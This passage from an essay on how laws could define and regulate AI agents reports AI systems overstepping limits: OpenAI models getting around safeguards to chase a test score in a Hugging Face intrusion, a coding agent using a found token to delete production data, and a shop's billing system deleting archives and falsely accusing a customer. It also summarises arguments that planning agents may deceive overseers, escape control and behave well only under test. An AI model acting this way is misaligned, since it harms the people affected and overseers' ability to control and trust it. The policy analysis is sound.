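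The consultation on the draft closed on June 23, and the Commission had apparently not published a final version by early December. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in final form on July 20, cover only when people must be told that they are dealing with AI. Even final guidelines on high-risk systems would not bind the courts.

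### American bills that name agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give people the right to let software act for them on large online platforms. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), the June draft defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent "expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large platform on that user's behalf. The authorization must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it has had at least 50 million US customers or subscribers in any of the previous twelve months.

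The photo shop's storage company might be that large, but the shop's system would still fall outside the definition because the owner never authorized an agent or wrote down any limits. The definition in effect describes a well-managed agent, so the bill is less likely to cover systems that people set up carelessly.

This makes sense for a bill about access, because a platform should have to admit only agents whose authority it can check, but it would work badly as a safety rule. According to the summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and avoid foreseeable harm to the user. The duty to avoid harm would not protect the photo shop's customer, because she was not the system's user. The FTC would also have to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' mistakes, but the summary mentions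 only harm to businesses and the government.

Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. One of the bill's duties would be useful in a system that picks its own partners. A registered agent would need the user's express consent to pass its authority to anyone else, so it could not, on its own, give a customer's file to a debt-collection agent it had just found. A scaffold that nobody registers would have no such duty. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, notes that the bill does not deal with agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. The photo shop's scaffold raises a similar difficulty because it uses the shop's own account.

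The Hawley-Murphy bill would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents, but reports on it explain who would be liable more clearly than what counts as an agent. 葉, a journalist, describes an AI agent as an AI system that can carry out tasks autonomously, which is not the bill's legal wording. The photo shop's system would meet that description, but it might not meet a narrower definition that required somebody to have designed or sold it as an agent.

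The definition of "agent" makes no difference in the photo shop's case, because the system hacked nothing. It would matter if the system had broken into the employer's personnel records to find the customer's manager, because the defendants could argue that a billing automation is not an agent. Congress could remove that argument by making the law cover hacking by any AI system. This would add little burden for ordinary businesses, since the law still wouldn't apply to systems that don't break into anything.

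A House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would leave more of the question to engineers. It would direct the standards institute NIST to write standards and best practices for securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). NIST's standards are usually voluntary, and a shop owner who has bought automated billing software has no obvious reason to look up advice about agents.

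### The case for regulating agency itself

Supporters of a special rule for agents argue that a list of purposes will always miss some dangerous systems, because a capable agent can move from one purpose to another. In the journal *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues made the case for the most advanced agents in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). Their subject is the long-term planning agent, an algorithm designed to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The argument runs roughly as follows:

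1. A system that plans far ahead has a reason to keep control of whatever it needs for its goal.
2. People who can switch it off or withhold its reward stand in the way, so it also has a reason to deceive them or escape their control.
3. A sufficiently capable system could behave well during a test and badly afterwards, so passing the test would not show that it is safe.
4. Governments should therefore forbid companies to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

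The Hugging Face intrusion gives the argument some support, because OpenAI's models got around safeguards while pursuing a test score. It is weaker evidence for the third step, since the behavior was discovered during a test. The proposal would not cover the photo shop's system, because nobody there designed a long-term planner and the system is at best mediocre at planning.

A 2025 proposal by Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo could reach much smaller systems. Their "Risk Jump", as Nugteren describes it, would automatically classify any highly autonomous system as high-risk under the EU AI Act, whatever its purpose. Nugteren thinks the principle deserves serious consideration but would not treat autonomy as a yes-or-no question. She would look at whether the system can start actions long after the original instruction and at how sensitive its tools are. An agent that only queries a search engine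 is very different from one that can move money or send messages.

The photo shop's system would probably qualify on both grounds, because it was still choosing new measures six weeks after the instruction, and it could delete private archives and write to anyone. The Risk Jump would therefore have covered a harmful system that the list of purposes leaves out.

There is a legal objection and an economic one. Nugteren connects the idea with Article 7, which lets the Commission add to the high-risk list without a new law. But the version the EU adopted in 2024 only permits additions within the areas already listed, such as employment and education, so a trigger that ignores the area would probably need new legislation.

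The economic objection is that compliance can cost more than the losses it prevents. In the example of the 10,000 shops, even a rule that prevented every loss would be worth no more than $6 a year per shop, far less than the cost of a formal risk assessment with technical documentation. A high degree of autonomy might justify a light duty, such as a permissions check, but not everything the Act requires of a system that screens job applicants.

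### Measuring agency from outside

A law that regulates agency needs a way to recognize it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an observer can do this without examining a system's inner workings. The observer takes what he called the intentional stance, predicting the system's behavior from the beliefs and aims it ought to have instead of from its physics or design. People do this when they play chess against a computer and expect it to protect its queen. For Dennett, having beliefs and aims means being reliably predictable in this way. He accepted that even a thermostat qualifies in a minimal sense, which is a problem for legislators who don't want to regulate thermostats.

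*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, proposed a stricter test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

An inspector could try this on a copy of the photo shop's system by adding a $50 fee to the storage bill for each archive deleted and letting the system read about the fee. If the system stops deleting archives, the deletions depended on their effect on costs. If it keeps deleting them for many nights, it may only be repeating a line in the notes. The inspector has to allow some time because the definition includes systems that need to learn before they adapt.

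The result also depends on what the inspector counts as the system. The program at bordeebook would have kept multiplying its rival's price by 1.270589 even if high prices had driven away every buyer, so it would fail the test. But the program and the bookseller together might pass, because the bookseller could notice the lost sales and change the multiplier.

#### A score for goal-directedness

Both approaches give a rough idea of whether something is an agent, but a regulator might want a number. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better a system's choices can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

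For a goal $U$ and a system that behaves according to $\pi$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log_2 \pi'(d_t\mid x_t)-\log_2\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right].$$

Here $d_t$ is the system's choice at step $t$, $x_t$ is what it can observe beforehand, and $n_t$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains idealized pursuers of the goal, from one that ignores it to one that always serves it as well as possible. Each is as random as possible for its level of success (hence "maximum entropy"), so it assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal. The formula uses the pursuer that best predicts the real system, averaging over what the real system does.

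Suppose an inspector gives a copy of the photo shop's system two ways to send a reminder, email and text message. Each night the inspector blocks one of them at random, and the system can see which one still works. The supposed goal is to get the reminder through, worth 1 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The idealized pursuers then choose the working route with probability

$$q=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+1},$$

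where $\beta=0$ means indifference to the goal and larger values mean stronger pursuit. If the system picks the working route on 90% of nights, $q=0.9$ gives the best predictions, and the score for one night is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53$$

bits, out of a possible 1. An old-fashioned script that always sends email would get through half the time and score 0. Anyone who had read the script could predict it perfectly, but knowing the supposed goal would not help.

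This matches the ordinary idea of goal-directed behavior quite well, but a legislator could not simply write "more than 0.5 bits" into a law. Scores add up over time. A system that chose the working route on only 60% of nights would score about 0.03 bits a night but about 1.2 bits over six weeks, more than the better system scores in one night. A regulator could correct for this by dividing by the highest possible score. The choice of goal is a bigger problem. If the inspector assumed the goal was to use email, the same script would get a perfect score, so the inspector would have to choose a list of plausible goals before seeing the results.

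#### What an inspector would need

The photo shop's system has several owners, and the inspector would need something from almost all of them.

| What the inspector needs | Who can supply it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version of the model | Model maker | An update halfway through could change the result |
| The scaffold's code, settings and timer | Volunteers and freelancer | The aim lasts only because the scaffold keeps running |
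| The instruction and notes file | Shop | Without them, the test would examine a different system |
| Test accounts | Storage and email companies | The inspector can block routes without harming anyone |
| A boundary, a set of options and a list of goals | Regulator | Each of these choices can change the score |

The inspector would also need enough runs. In the test with two routes, a system that chose at random would pick the working route at least 15 times out of 20 in about 2% of such 20-run tests. Twenty runs are therefore enough to detect strong goal pursuit, but detecting a weak tendency would take hundreds.

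A test result might not hold outside the setting where the test was run. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small shop from a vending machine. An improved version, with a second AI agent as its chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A laboratory score might be an equally poor guide to how a system will behave at a photo shop. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

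Agency can be measured from outside, but only in relation to a particular goal, boundary and setting. Such measurements could be useful in an investigation after serious harm, or in tests of the most powerful systems, where experts can spend weeks on one case. They are much less practical for deciding whether a law applies to each of 10,000 small businesses, because a freelancer has to know that before starting to use the tools.

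### Triggers based on actions, access and effects

A legislature can avoid these difficulties by writing rules that don't depend on whether a system is an agent. Nannini and colleagues argue that the field an agent works in, the external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect determine which EU laws apply to it. Most agents have a similar internal design, so their design is little help in working out which laws apply.

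The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already applies when a business processes personal data with software, whether or not the software is an agent. Sending the customer's employer a false accusation that names her would probably breach the regulation, and people who suffer financial loss from a breach can claim compensation. In Europe, this would give her another way to seek the $40,000 in lost pay, besides negligence and defamation, without a court having to decide what an agent is.

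A rule of this kind can look at what a system does, what it is able to reach, or what happens as a result.

| Trigger | Possible rule | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Permanent deletion of someone else's files has to wait 48 hours | At each request | Legislators have to list dangerous actions in advance |
| Access | Software that can delete customers' files and write to strangers needs a named owner and an approval step | Before launch | Access can grow during a run |
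| Effect | A business pays if its software destroys private files or spreads a false accusation | After the harm | The archive is already gone |

The access rule would have helped the photo shop most, because it would have applied from the first day. The freelancer could also have checked for it in the connectors' settings. The action rule would have saved the archive but not stopped the email to the employer. The effect rule would cover both losses, whatever kind of software caused them, but the customer would still need to find out that software had caused them.

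Leaving the word "agent" out of a law does not guarantee that it will work. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorized access and never mentions agents, but its intent requirement makes it a poor fit for the Hugging Face intrusion. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that hacking laws are supposed to be "technology neutral", and doubted that amending the act would help. Other experts told Johnson that the FTC could treat hacks by agents as an unfair or deceptive business practice. That approach is a better fit for goals that nobody chose because, at least for unfairness, harm to consumers matters more than intent.

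### Catching too much or too little

A broad trigger catches ordinary automation as well as dangerous systems. Backup programs delete old files every night, and shops have sent automatic payment reminders for decades. Suppose a law requires the $2 yearly check of permissions. For the 10,000 shops that run systems like the photo shop's, the checks cost $20,000 a year and prevent $30,000 in losses. If the law also covers $n$ harmless programs, it is worth having only if

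$$2\times(10{,}000+n)<30{,}000,$$

which means fewer than 5,000 harmless programs. A law that covered every automatic reminder would go far beyond that. One that covered only software able both to delete customers' files and to write to strangers might stay below it, because few backup programs need to email anybody.

The European definition limits overreach by excluding programs that only follow rules people wrote by hand. That saves many businesses from pointless paperwork, but it also excludes a simple faulty script that deletes all of a shop's photo archives. Customers lose their pictures whether or not the program inferred anything. The exclusion is easier to defend for duties that address unpredictable behavior than for rules about compensation.

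A narrow trigger gives businesses a reason to rename or split their systems to avoid it. Renaming a system does not work against a definition based on function, such as Article 3(1), though it might work against a law that covers only products sold as agents. Splitting is harder to prevent. The freelancer could run one scaffold that deletes files and another that sends emails, so neither has both powers. If both read the same notes file, they would behave much as before. One remedy, based on the reasoning in the Commission's draft guidelines, is to add up the powers of all linked programs that one business controls. This would not help if another company ran the second scaffold.

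Some systems would escape a narrow rule without anyone trying to evade it. A law that covered only programs running continuously for more than a day would miss the photo shop's scaffold, which shuts down every night. To cover it, the law would have to consider whether saved notes and a timer let the work continue after each shutdown. A rule that exempted any system with human approval would also be weak, because an owner who stopped reading the notes after a few weeks would probably also start approving every request without reading it.

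It is more practical to decide which software a rule covers by what the software can access than by whether it counts as an agent, but access can change after launch. At PocketOS, a list of approved permissions would have made the coding agent look harmless, because it could delete production data only after it found a token that allowed it to. To catch such cases, a rule based on access would have to cover every credential the software can reach, and the companies that issue credentials would have to state plainly what each one allows.

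Railway's 48-hour delay avoids the problem for deletions, because Railway does not need to know whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request. No supplier can protect people from a false accusation as simply, because an email service cannot take back a message the employer has already read.
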